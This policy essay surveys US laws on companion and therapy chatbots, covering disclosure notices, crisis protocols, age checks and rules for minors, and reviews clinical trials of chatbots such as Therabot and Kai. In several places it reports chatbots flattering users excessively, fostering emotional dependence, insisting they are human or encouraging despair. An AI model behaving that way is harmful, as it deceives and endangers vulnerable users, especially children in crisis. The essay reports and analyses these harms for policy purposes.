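California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, has a wider definition. It covers AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help, some video game characters, and simple voice-activated speakers. Before Newsom signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the definition could cover even a bank's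 financial wellness bot if the bot also met a social need.

The two states differ most in whom operators must notify. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. This notice comes at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. In California, operators must notify an adult only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. They must send reminders every three hours only to users they know to be minors, and these reminders must also suggest taking a break.

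In New York, an adult who talks to an AI companion for seven hours would get a notice at the start that it is not human, and two more during the conversation. In California, she might get none, because a user who has chosen and named an AI companion is unlikely to think it is human.

California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and replaces them with a longer set of rules for children, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The main new duties begin on 1 July 2027. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January, as is usual for California statutes, children there will have no statutory three-hour reminder for six months.

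New York and California both forbid operators to offer a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. California requires a referral too, and its protocol must also prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. A New York operator could satisfy the wording of section 1701 by showing a helpline number, even if the chatbot's next reply was harmful. California operators must also publish details of their protocol online.

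From 1 July 2027, California operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports will give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols, without personal information about users. The office will post the data online.

New York relies on its attorney general, who can act before anyone is hurt and seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703*. In California, anyone injured by an operator's violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. They do not have to wait for an official to act, but they must prove an injury and connect it to the violation.

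### What the twelve companion laws require

By September 2026 ten more states had passed companion laws, bringing the total to twelve. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027, according to Tobey and colleagues. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a crisis protocol. All but New York's and Rhode Island's set extra duties when the user is a minor. New York has since passed a separate law for minors that takes effect on 1 January 2027, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

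Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All of the laws except Hawaii's exempt business tools and other narrow uses.

| State | In effect | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Notices every three hours for all users |
| California | January 2026 | Annual reports on crisis referrals; private right of action |
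| Hawaii | By September 2026 | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Colorado | 2027 | Limits on claiming to belong to a licensed profession, including law and dietetics |
| Connecticut | 2027 | No companion for minors if certain harmful interactions are foreseeable |
| Georgia | 2027 | Escalation when signs of crisis are repeated or severe |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Broad coverage of conversational chatbots |
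| Oregon | 2027 | Clinical best practices for users who remain in crisis |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No extra duties for minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Chatbots may not claim to be human to any user |

Washington requires operators to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age, whereas several other states require this only for minors. A disclosure notice alone does not prevent such claims, because a chatbot can display one at the top of the screen and still insist, when a user asks, that it is a real woman living in Seattle.

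Several companion laws restrict claims to provide professional mental health care. Colorado also restricts claims to be another kind of health care provider, a dietitian, or an attorney. This wider list is also relevant to mental health, because a person with an eating disorder might trust a supposed dietitian as readily as a supposed psychologist.

Oregon is the only one of the twelve to apply clinical standards to the chatbot's response. Its operators must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what more the chatbot should do when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Hawaii's reference to evidence is about measurement. Tobey and colleagues treat it as the only other mention of clinical practice, but California's SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". SB 243 does not name a method,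 so operators have to choose one and defend the choice if a regulator or court questions it.

### How a crisis protocol works

If a man writes to a companion chatbot that his family would be better off without him, the operator's software must first recognise the message as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts. The New York and California statutes leave the technique to the operator. A simple system searches for particular words and would probably miss this message, which mentions neither death nor suicide. A more capable system uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to estimate how likely a message is to express suicidal thoughts, and raises an alert when the estimate passes a threshold.

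The operator has to choose the classifier's threshold. A high threshold misses people who speak indirectly, joke about their despair or use slang that was rare in the classifier's training data. Lowering it catches more of them, but also flags a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, a mother grieving for her son, or someone describing a crisis he recovered from years ago.

Because most conversations have nothing to do with suicide, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of a million conversations contain a real expression of suicidal thoughts. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would catch 900, miss 100, and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alert in twelve would be genuine.

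Once the system has detected a risk, it must refer the user to help. In New York this means showing a notice that points to a crisis service such as 988, the national suicide and crisis line. The statute doesn't ensure that the man in the example calls the number. A standard message may also seem dismissive if it abruptly replaces a warm conversation. A better protocol would keep the chatbot talking to him, stop it from agreeing that his family would be happier without him, and make it as easy as possible for him to call.

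If he keeps writing this way, some states require the operator to do more. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon call for escalation when signs of crisis are repeated or severe. From July 2027, California will require escalation for children when the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators would have to alert parents, but the enacted text also lets them respond by connecting the child directly to a helpline.

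A mistaken helpline referral wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a mistaken alert to parents or the police may violate the user's privacy and deter them from ever confiding in anyone again. The operator may also not know who or where an adult user is. These are good reasons for states to require a referral on modest evidence and to demand much stronger evidence before anyone contacts a third party.

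The last step is keeping a record. California's annual reports will count the referrals that operators issue, including false alarms but not people in danger whom the system missed. If an operator's total doubles, its users may be in greater distress, or it may have more users or a more sensitive classifier.

### Whether reminders help an isolated user

Someone who has talked to an AI companion for months usually knows that it is a machine, and may confide in it because a machine will not gossip or think less of her. New York requires a notice reminding her of this every three hours, whatever she is discussing, even a plan to end her life. She learns nothing new from the notice, and if she has nobody else to confide in, it may remind her of that when she is most vulnerable.

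Supporters can answer that disclosure is partly a matter of honesty, whatever its effect on mood. The lawsuits over Character.AI's supposed therapists allege that some users are misled. Reminders to take a break serve a separate purpose, since a pause might let a user sleep or call a friend. JCOTS lists weak ways of ending a conversation among the features associated with emotional harm.

The evidence so far supports neither side firmly. JCOTS found little proof that particular design features cause harm across the population, and warned that legislators would be acting with "untested policy solutions". The case for requiring a notice that the chatbot is an AI is strongest when a user first meets it and when she asks what it is, and Utah's law covers both moments. The case for repeating the notice on a timer depends much more on its effects. If a state keeps the timer, it could at least let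 operators hold the notice back during a crisis so that it doesn't interrupt a referral.

### Distress that builds gradually

Crisis protocols respond to what a user says, so they can miss people who deteriorate without mentioning suicide. A man might become convinced over several weeks that he has made a world-changing discovery, stop sleeping and stop speaking to his sister because she doubts him, all without sending a single message that triggers an alert. JCOTS associates chatbot harms especially with sustained use, and lists delusional spirals and emotional dependence alongside suicide.

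Several states have responded by requiring protocols to also cover dangers such as severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders. Oregon's rule on users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts covers more than one message, but it still applies only after an explicit sign of such thoughts.

A law could go further and require operators to look for gradual changes in mood. The software would then have to infer a person's mental state from months of private conversation, which would produce false alarms. Illinois forbids therapists to let AI detect their clients' emotions, so it would be odd for a state to require such detection from a companion app with no clinician to check the result. An explicit trigger is easier for operators to apply and courts to enforce, and it identifies some of the people in most immediate danger.

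JCOTS recommends that legislators target design features rather than content. A chatbot might do less damage over weeks of use if it flattered less, encouraged the user to see other people and made conversations easy to end, and the operator would not have to diagnose the user. Utah requires procedures that put users' mental health ahead of engagement, but only in the policies filed by companies that want the defence. New York's article 47 and California's SB 243 contain no comparable duty toward adults.

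## The case for stricter rules when the user is a child

Many people who would let adults confide in any chatbot still want stricter rules for children. Their main argument comes from developmental psychology. Its best-known advocate is Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association (APA), who warned that chatbots give children a false sense of intimacy by constantly agreeing with them.

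From around puberty, young people become much more sensitive to approval and rejection, while their ability to weigh consequences and restrain impulses keeps developing into their twenties. Friends get bored, disagree and take offence, and a teenager learns from this how to apologise and how to tell loyalty from flattery. A companion chatbot may approve of almost anything he types, at any hour. An adult with long experience of friendship may notice that the praise means little, but a 13-year-old has less to compare it with and may conclude that he is right and that the chatbot understands him.

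The APA made a similar argument in a June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents. It warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a bot tells them.

There is fairly good evidence that adolescents are unusually open to social influence. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had people of different ages play a driving game, either alone or with two peers. Playing with peers made the adolescents take many more risks but had little effect on the adults. But those peers were real people in the same room, and a chatbot may not influence a teenager in the same way.

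Evidence about chatbots themselves is thinner. The Stanford study of sycophancy did not compare adolescents with adults. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119 cites it to show that sycophancy also harms people outside "vulnerable populations", which supports rules for everyone at least as well as special rules for children. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its own analysis that many studies point to the addictive nature of chatbots but also include calls for further research. Researchers would need to compare heavy users with similar teenagers who use chatbots little, over a period of months, to learn whether heavy use damages teenagers' friendships or judgement.

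The developmental argument doesn't single out 18. The APA's advisory treated adolescence as ages 10 to 25 and cautioned that age is an unreliable marker of maturity. In RAND's survey, people aged 18 to 21 were the most likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice. States still use an age cutoff, as they do for voting and contracts, because nobody could test every user's maturity.

### Connecticut's limit on mental health services

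Connecticut has come closest to banning chatbots from giving mental health advice to young people. Its governor signed SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026), and the rules on companion chatbots take effect on 1 January 2027.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), as enacted, protects minors whose age the operator either knows or has grounds to suspect. The operator may not provide a companion chatbot to such a user unless it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent certain behaviour, including "offering mental health services".

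The act defines a mental health service as one that an operator provides to "arrest, reverse, ameliorate or stabilize a patient's psychiatric disability". Its examples include counselling, crisis intervention, peer support and anything that would require a licence if a human did it. The definition covers a chatbot that takes a depressed 15-year-old through weekly exercises to change her thinking, but it may not cover one that comforts a boy after a break-up, because he isn't a patient and sadness isn't a psychiatric disability.

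A chatbot may offer mental health services to minors if it meets four conditions:

- its purpose is to deliver such services;
- its developers follow clinical best practices and have established who is accountable for any harm;
- the user and the user's treating professional can easily find out what it does, what its limits are and how it handles data;
- it states at the start of every interaction that it is not a licensed professional, and nobody markets it as a substitute for one.

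The exception requires neither a clinical trial nor federal approval. It mentions the user's treating professional but doesn't clearly require the user to have one.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes a stricter version of the bill than the one enacted. That version would have barred a companion chatbot for minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" offering mental health services. Its exception required peer-reviewed trial data and a licensed professional using the chatbot as part of a patient's treatment plan. The enacted law contains none of these provisions. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) notes that a Senate amendment modified the provisions on AI companions.

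Tobey and colleagues' survey of the twelve companion laws also relies on the stricter text. It attributes the foreseeability test to Connecticut and groups the state with those whose laws cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Connecticut's enacted law covers only systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the law also exempts narrow, task-specific tools, unless their main function is to discuss mental health.

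A language model can produce almost any sentence, so a company with millions of young users can foresee that its chatbot will eventually offer one of them something like therapy. DLA Piper warned that the stricter text might therefore work as a ban on chatbots for minors. The enacted text, by contrast, lets a company serve minors if its precautions are at least as good as the industry's, even if they sometimes fail. But companies largely set that standard themselves, so the law requires little if most of them take few precautions.

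Other items on Connecticut's list closely follow the developmental argument. A companion chatbot may not try to keep a minor talking by praising them excessively, or by acting lonely or guilty when they want to stop. It also may not discourage a minor from seeking help from a licensed professional or an appropriate adult. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules.

### California's second attempt

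California also shifted its test from what a chatbot can do to what its operator has done. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have barred companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared the bill could lead to a total ban for minors, and he promised to help develop another the following year.

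Supporters of AB 1064 could answer that a company shouldn't give children a product it can't stop from encouraging suicide. If no company could pass the test, that would show how unsafe the products were. Newsom's objection is strongest for harms that are rare or hard to define, because a model that almost never causes them would fail the test along with one that causes them daily.

The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, first joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure to regulate chatbots, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The two organisations halted the effort after child safety advocates and other groups criticised both the measure and how they had proposed it. Bauer-Kahan then worked with Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on SB 1119, which lets children use companion chatbots but regulates how.

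The legislature named SB 1119 Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The Senate passed it 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*. In the release, Raine's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

From 1 July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) also sets defaults for child users that only a parent can change. The chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17. It may not send push notifications. A child can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day.

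California's law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health. It exempts products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates as medical devices and that are subject to HIPAA. This exemption is much narrower than Connecticut's, which a developer can meet without involving a federal agency. California's law also targets excessive flattery, claims of a special understanding of the child, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

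An independent auditor must check each operator's compliance by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, and every two years after that. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a shorter one online, but the attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause". Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, so until then the audits may miss small companion apps, including some that take fewer precautions than the large companies do.

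Under California's SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm because an operator broke the rules on crisis response, default settings or harmful outputs can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order. A parent can sue on the child's behalf. Claims for emotional harm must involve serious distress, and claims for financial harm must exceed $1,000. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. WilmerHale found that SB 1119 was the only AI or privacy bill California enacted in 2026 that gave injured people a new right to sue.

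The final law is milder than the version the Assembly's privacy committee considered in July. That version would have required annual audits, given the attorney general every report, let researchers study the audit data, and allowed punitive damages. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the bill overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that its costs would fall hardest on startups. Children Now and Encode supported the bill but wanted it stronger.

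### The GUARD Act and Congress

The GUARD Act would go further than Connecticut and California, which let companies serve minors if they take precautions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025 with a ban on providing AI companions to anyone under 18, whatever precautions a company takes. Their definition of a companion included chatbots designed to simulate friendship or "therapeutic communication", so it covered therapy chatbots as well as simulated romantic partners.

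The original bill would also have required chatbot companies to verify the age of every user, including adults using a chatbot for ordinary tasks such as making a spreadsheet. A typed date of birth would not have counted as proof.

By the summer of 2026, Congress had not agreed on any rule for children's use of chatbots. On 29 June the House overwhelmingly approved a package of children's online safety bills, but disagreements with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, some of which dealt with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The GUARD Act was still a proposal then.

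Other members of Congress have offered narrower ideas. In July 2026, Senator Rick Scott proposed stopping children from using AI as a therapist (Arcand, 2026, *Proposal Aims to Prevent Children From Using AI As a Therapist*). Meanwhile, states kept passing their own rules to fill what PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) called a "policy vacuum".

### How a company is supposed to know a user's age

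A rule for children works only if the operator can tell who is a child. SB 243, California's 2025 companion law, limited its extra protections to users the operator "knows" are minors, which gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. Most of the companion laws also apply when the operator has reason to know that a user is a minor. If a user writes that she is dreading eighth grade, the operator has reason to think she is a minor, even if she entered a false birthday when she signed up.

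Colorado and Georgia require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, according to Tobey and colleagues. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that a minor will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. The operator of a chatbot without such features may therefore not have to estimate users' ages, even if many of them are depressed teenagers.

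Under SB 1119, operators in California can either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. An operator that determines age starts with a signal from the user's phone or computer. The person who sets up the device enters the user's age, and the operating system or app store then tells each app the user's age bracket. AB 1043, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, created this system (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

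The signal reveals little about the user, since the app receives an age bracket but no name or identity document. But it is only as accurate as the age someone entered during setup. If a 14-year-old uses her mother's old phone, or claims to be an adult when setting up her own, the phone will send every app an adult age bracket.

Stronger methods have other problems:

- **Identity documents** are fairly accurate, but many teenagers and some adults don't have one, and a child can borrow a parent's.
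- **Face scans** estimate age from a photograph or video. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested six such programs in 2024, typical errors were several years, and the programs were usually less accurate on women's faces.
- **Behavioural estimates** infer age from what users write and when they are online. They need no document, but the operator has to analyse private conversations.

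An error of three years in estimating age matters a great deal when the user is around 18. To keep out nearly all 17-year-olds, a company might accept a face scan only if it estimates the user's age at 25 or older. The company would then have to ask for an identity document from many people in their early twenties, who are among the most likely to seek this kind of advice.

Those documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to settle disputes about their age. A leak could do more harm if users had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, because it could connect those conversations to their legal names. People who confide in a chatbot because they can do so anonymously may stop if they have to submit a driving licence.

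A California operator can avoid these age checks by treating every user as a child. It must keep the child settings in place, including the limit of two hours a day, unless it actually knows that a user is an adult. A lonely 60-year-old would therefore get the same restricted companion as a 13-year-old. Most companies will probably prefer to check ages.

### The teenager with nobody else to tell

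A gay 15-year-old boy whose father has said he would throw out a gay son can't talk to his parents, and he may be afraid that a teacher or a relative would tell them. A chatbot might be the first place he puts the problem into words. In RAND's survey, most young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody, and few had told a trusted adult.

For such reasons, Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes blanket bans and age verification. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, she argues for safeguards that address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools (Ambrose, 2026). She also favours stronger parental controls, but those wouldn't help this boy, because his father would set them. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, the Electronic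 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to a federal bill on parental control of chatbots (Mullin, 2026).

California's law deals with part of this problem. Operators must let parents switch off a companion chatbot for a child under 16, so the boy's father could do this if their accounts were linked. The law no longer requires this option once the boy turns 16. Without a linked account, he can still use the chatbot within the default limits. In a crisis, the operator can refer him to the helpline instead of alerting his parents. If it does alert them, it must tell him, and it must not alert them if doing so would put him at risk of serious harm.

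Supporters of stricter rules reply that the chatbot may be a poor confidant because it is so easy to talk to. If it is always available and agrees with everything the boy writes, he may put off telling an aunt or a school counsellor who could give him somewhere to stay. Connecticut and California both try to stop chatbots from talking children out of going to an appropriate adult. Under that wording, a chatbot could suggest someone other than the father.

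The reply is a persuasive reason to change how the chatbot behaves, but a weaker reason to take the chatbot away, because it assumes that the boy would then turn to a person. He might call a helpline, but he might also tell no one, or move to an obscure app that ignores the law, so a ban risks isolating some of the children it is meant to protect. Researchers could study this by following teenagers before and after a state restricts access.

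Under the GUARD Act as introduced, he could still have used general-purpose chatbots that weren't designed for companionship or therapy. But he would have had to prove his age first, and at 15 he might have needed his father's help to do that.

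## The case for keeping chatbots available

A ban on AI therapy protects people only if they turn to something better. Some would see a therapist, talk to a friend or buy a workbook, but many would get no help at all. Opponents of bans argue that, for people who would otherwise get no help, chatbots should be compared with having none.

Nearly 58 million US adults have a mental illness diagnosis, and the share of patients with one rose by 39.8% between 2019 and 2023, according to Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures reported in *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* (Becker's Behavioral Health). In the federal government's 2024 survey on drug use and health, only about half of adults with a mental illness had received any treatment in the past year. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration estimated in August 2024 that about 122 million Americans lived in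 areas with too few mental health professionals.

Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who helped create the therapy chatbot Therabot, describes a worse shortage. He says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that there are 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. That ratio would mean about 36,000 providers for 58 million people. The United States has several hundred thousand licensed therapists, so he is probably counting only some of them. But many of the others have full caseloads, work far from the people who need them or don't accept their insurance.

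Price and waiting times also keep people from getting therapy. At $150 a session, a plausible price for someone without insurance, weekly therapy costs $7,800 a year, while many chatbots are free. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which waits for mental health services averaged more than three months. It also cites an estimate that 58% of people with clinical-level problems never seek professional help. Some feel too busy, and others want to handle their problems alone.

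Shame can also keep people from seeking help, and it is harder to fix with money. Kuta and colleagues point to evidence that people show sadness more readily, and worry less about being judged, when they believe they are talking to a computer. A man who would never tell his doctor that he cries in his car might tell a chatbot, which is available at any hour.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can treat mental illness comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, which Jacobson, the psychiatrist Michael Heinz and their colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. They recruited 210 US adults who had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

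Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four more. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which a fall of five points is clinically meaningful. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Therabot also reduced anxiety and concerns about weight, and at four weeks these effects were large by the usual research convention.

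In Dartmouth's trial of the chatbot Therabot, depression scores fell by about 3.5 points more among users than among people on the waiting list at four weeks, and by 3.7 points more at eight weeks, which is a substantial benefit. The 51% average reduction in symptoms that Dartmouth publicised also includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot. People on the waiting list improved too, as people often do if they join a trial when they feel especially bad.

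Jacobson compared the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so his comparison relies on other studies. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can show only that it is better than waiting, though that is the comparison that matters for someone who can't get therapy. The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope or disappointment may have affected their answers. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and they may have been better off than the people who struggle most to find care.

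Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need about 264,000 interventions over the same period. Heinz said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

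### Trials that compared chatbots with other help

In a larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues studied 995 distressed university students in Israel in 2025. For twelve weeks, a third used a chatbot called Kai, a third attended weekly group therapy with licensed psychologists, and a third waited for treatment. On a scale of 0 to 21, anxiety fell about two points more among Kai's users than in either of the other groups. Their depression scores fell about two points more than those of the students who waited. Kai did not reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

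The comparison with group therapy is less impressive than it looks, because group therapy did not reduce anxiety significantly more than waiting did. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports this result and notes that Anat Shoshani, who led the study, is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. The platform could pass users to human staff when it detected danger. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, an analysis of what appears to be the same trial, reports that the researchers excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders and that only 64.4% of participants completed the three-month follow-up. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the people most likely to come to harm.

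Kuta and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot, ChatMind, against ChatGPT. Both groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks, while a control group did nothing. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell moderately more in both chatbot groups than in the control group. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression scale or on measures of anxiety and well-being. ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. The researchers recruited some participants through an app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

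In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) told two groups of anxious young adults in China that an AI would counsel them, but one group was actually writing to trained psychology and psychiatry students. Anxiety fell in both groups, but not significantly more than among people who received no counselling. Participants counselled by the chatbot thought they had benefited less than those counselled by the students did. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model when the trial took place in 2024.

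A London trial came closest to the situation that opponents of bans describe. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, researchers offered the Wysa app to patients waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service. They invited 625 people, but only 76 entered the trial and 30 of those dropped out. Depression changed by about the same amount with Wysa as without it. With so few patients, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It does show that many people on a waiting list don't want a chatbot when offered one.

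| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with clinical symptoms | Waiting list | Depression fell 3.5 points more in four weeks |
| Kai | 995 students in Israel | Group therapy; waiting list | Anxiety fell about 2 points more than in either group |
| ChatMind | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT; no intervention | Better than no intervention on one of two depression scales; no significant difference from ChatGPT |
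| GPT-3.5 with therapy instructions | 90 anxious young adults in China | Student counsellors; no intervention | No significant advantage over no intervention |
| Wysa | 76 patients awaiting therapy in London | Control group without Wysa | Similar change in depression |

Reviews that pool many trials have similarly mixed results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a small to moderate benefit for depression and almost none for anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots chose from prepared replies instead of generating new ones, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Therabot.

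Another review, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, did find a benefit for anxiety in four comparisons among university students, but the comparison groups received little or no help. In two trials that compared a chatbot with another conversational program, the chatbot had no reliable advantage. Some of the benefit may come from putting one's troubles into words, whichever program is used.

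The evidence is thinnest for minors, the group legislators most want to protect. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pools trials on adolescents and young adults and reports small to moderate improvements in depression, anxiety and stress. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks with Woebot, a largely scripted chatbot, reduced depression about as well as clinician-led group therapy. The trials of Therabot, Kai and ChatMind, which generate their replies, enrolled only adults.

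### Why Therabot's results do not extend to ChatGPT

Therabot's developers and clinical advisers spent more than 100,000 hours on it and trained it on conversations that experts had written or selected. OpenAI built ChatGPT to help with almost anything. No clinician reads its replies to a depressed user, and OpenAI can update the model without running a new clinical trial. Researchers chose who could take part in the Therabot trial, but ChatGPT's users include people having manic episodes and children who have lied about their age.

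The encouraging result for ChatGPT in Kuta and colleagues' trial is the best evidence here that a general-purpose chatbot can help. But the trial tested GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, on adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. They agreed to talk to it three times a week for three weeks, which is quite different from confiding in ChatGPT for hours every night.

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models. Most of the studies used invented cases, a third tested the models on existing records, and only seven collected new data from live use. The reviewers concluded that the evidence did not support routine unsupervised use, especially for crises or therapeutic conversation. But they excluded self-help use outside clinical care, which is how most of the public uses chatbots.

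*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people use self-directed mental health programs much less in ordinary life than in trials. Therabot sent its trial participants daily prompts, and the staff expected to hear from them.

The same differences limit what reports of harm can show. If a companion chatbot encourages a teenager's despair, that doesn't prove that a monitored therapy chatbot would. This is a serious problem for the Illinois act, which leaves ChatGPT available but stops companies from offering Therabot as therapy, even though Therabot has the better trial results.

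### Why people may prefer a chatbot's answers

Supporters often cite studies in which people rate chatbots' answers above those of professionals. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions that licensed therapists had answered on a public website and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. Then 150 members of the public and 23 therapists rated the answers without being told at first that some came from AI. Both groups found the chatbots' answers clearer, more supportive and more respectful than the therapists'.

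The therapists on that website were writing short public replies to strangers, not treating clients they could question and come to know. The chatbots wrote longer answers with a more positive tone, which raters may simply have liked. The researchers also checked every answer for harmful content before anyone rated it, so the study could not measure how often a chatbot says something dangerous.

A pleasant answer can be bad treatment. Someone with a fear of contamination may be grateful to be told that her hands are clean, but repeated reassurance tends to keep the fear going. A therapist might refuse to reassure her, and she might rate that reply poorly even if it helped her.

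The participants did not treat their ratings as a reason to replace therapists. About three-quarters of participants from the public said they would rather seek help from a human. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot even for general information about mental health, and 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend one for the kind of advice clients get in therapy.

### Coaching between appointments

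Grow Therapy, a company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians, offers its clients an AI "coach" to use between appointments. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes 352,649 conversations with it. The coach helps clients practise skills from therapy, but its instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis.

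A second AI model checks each message while the coach prepares its reply. If it detects a serious danger, such as an active wish to die, the system pauses the conversation, shows the number for the 988 crisis line and alerts the client's therapist. The therapist can read the conversations and switch the coach off. Another model scores every conversation afterwards, and clinicians review a selection, starting with the most worrying.

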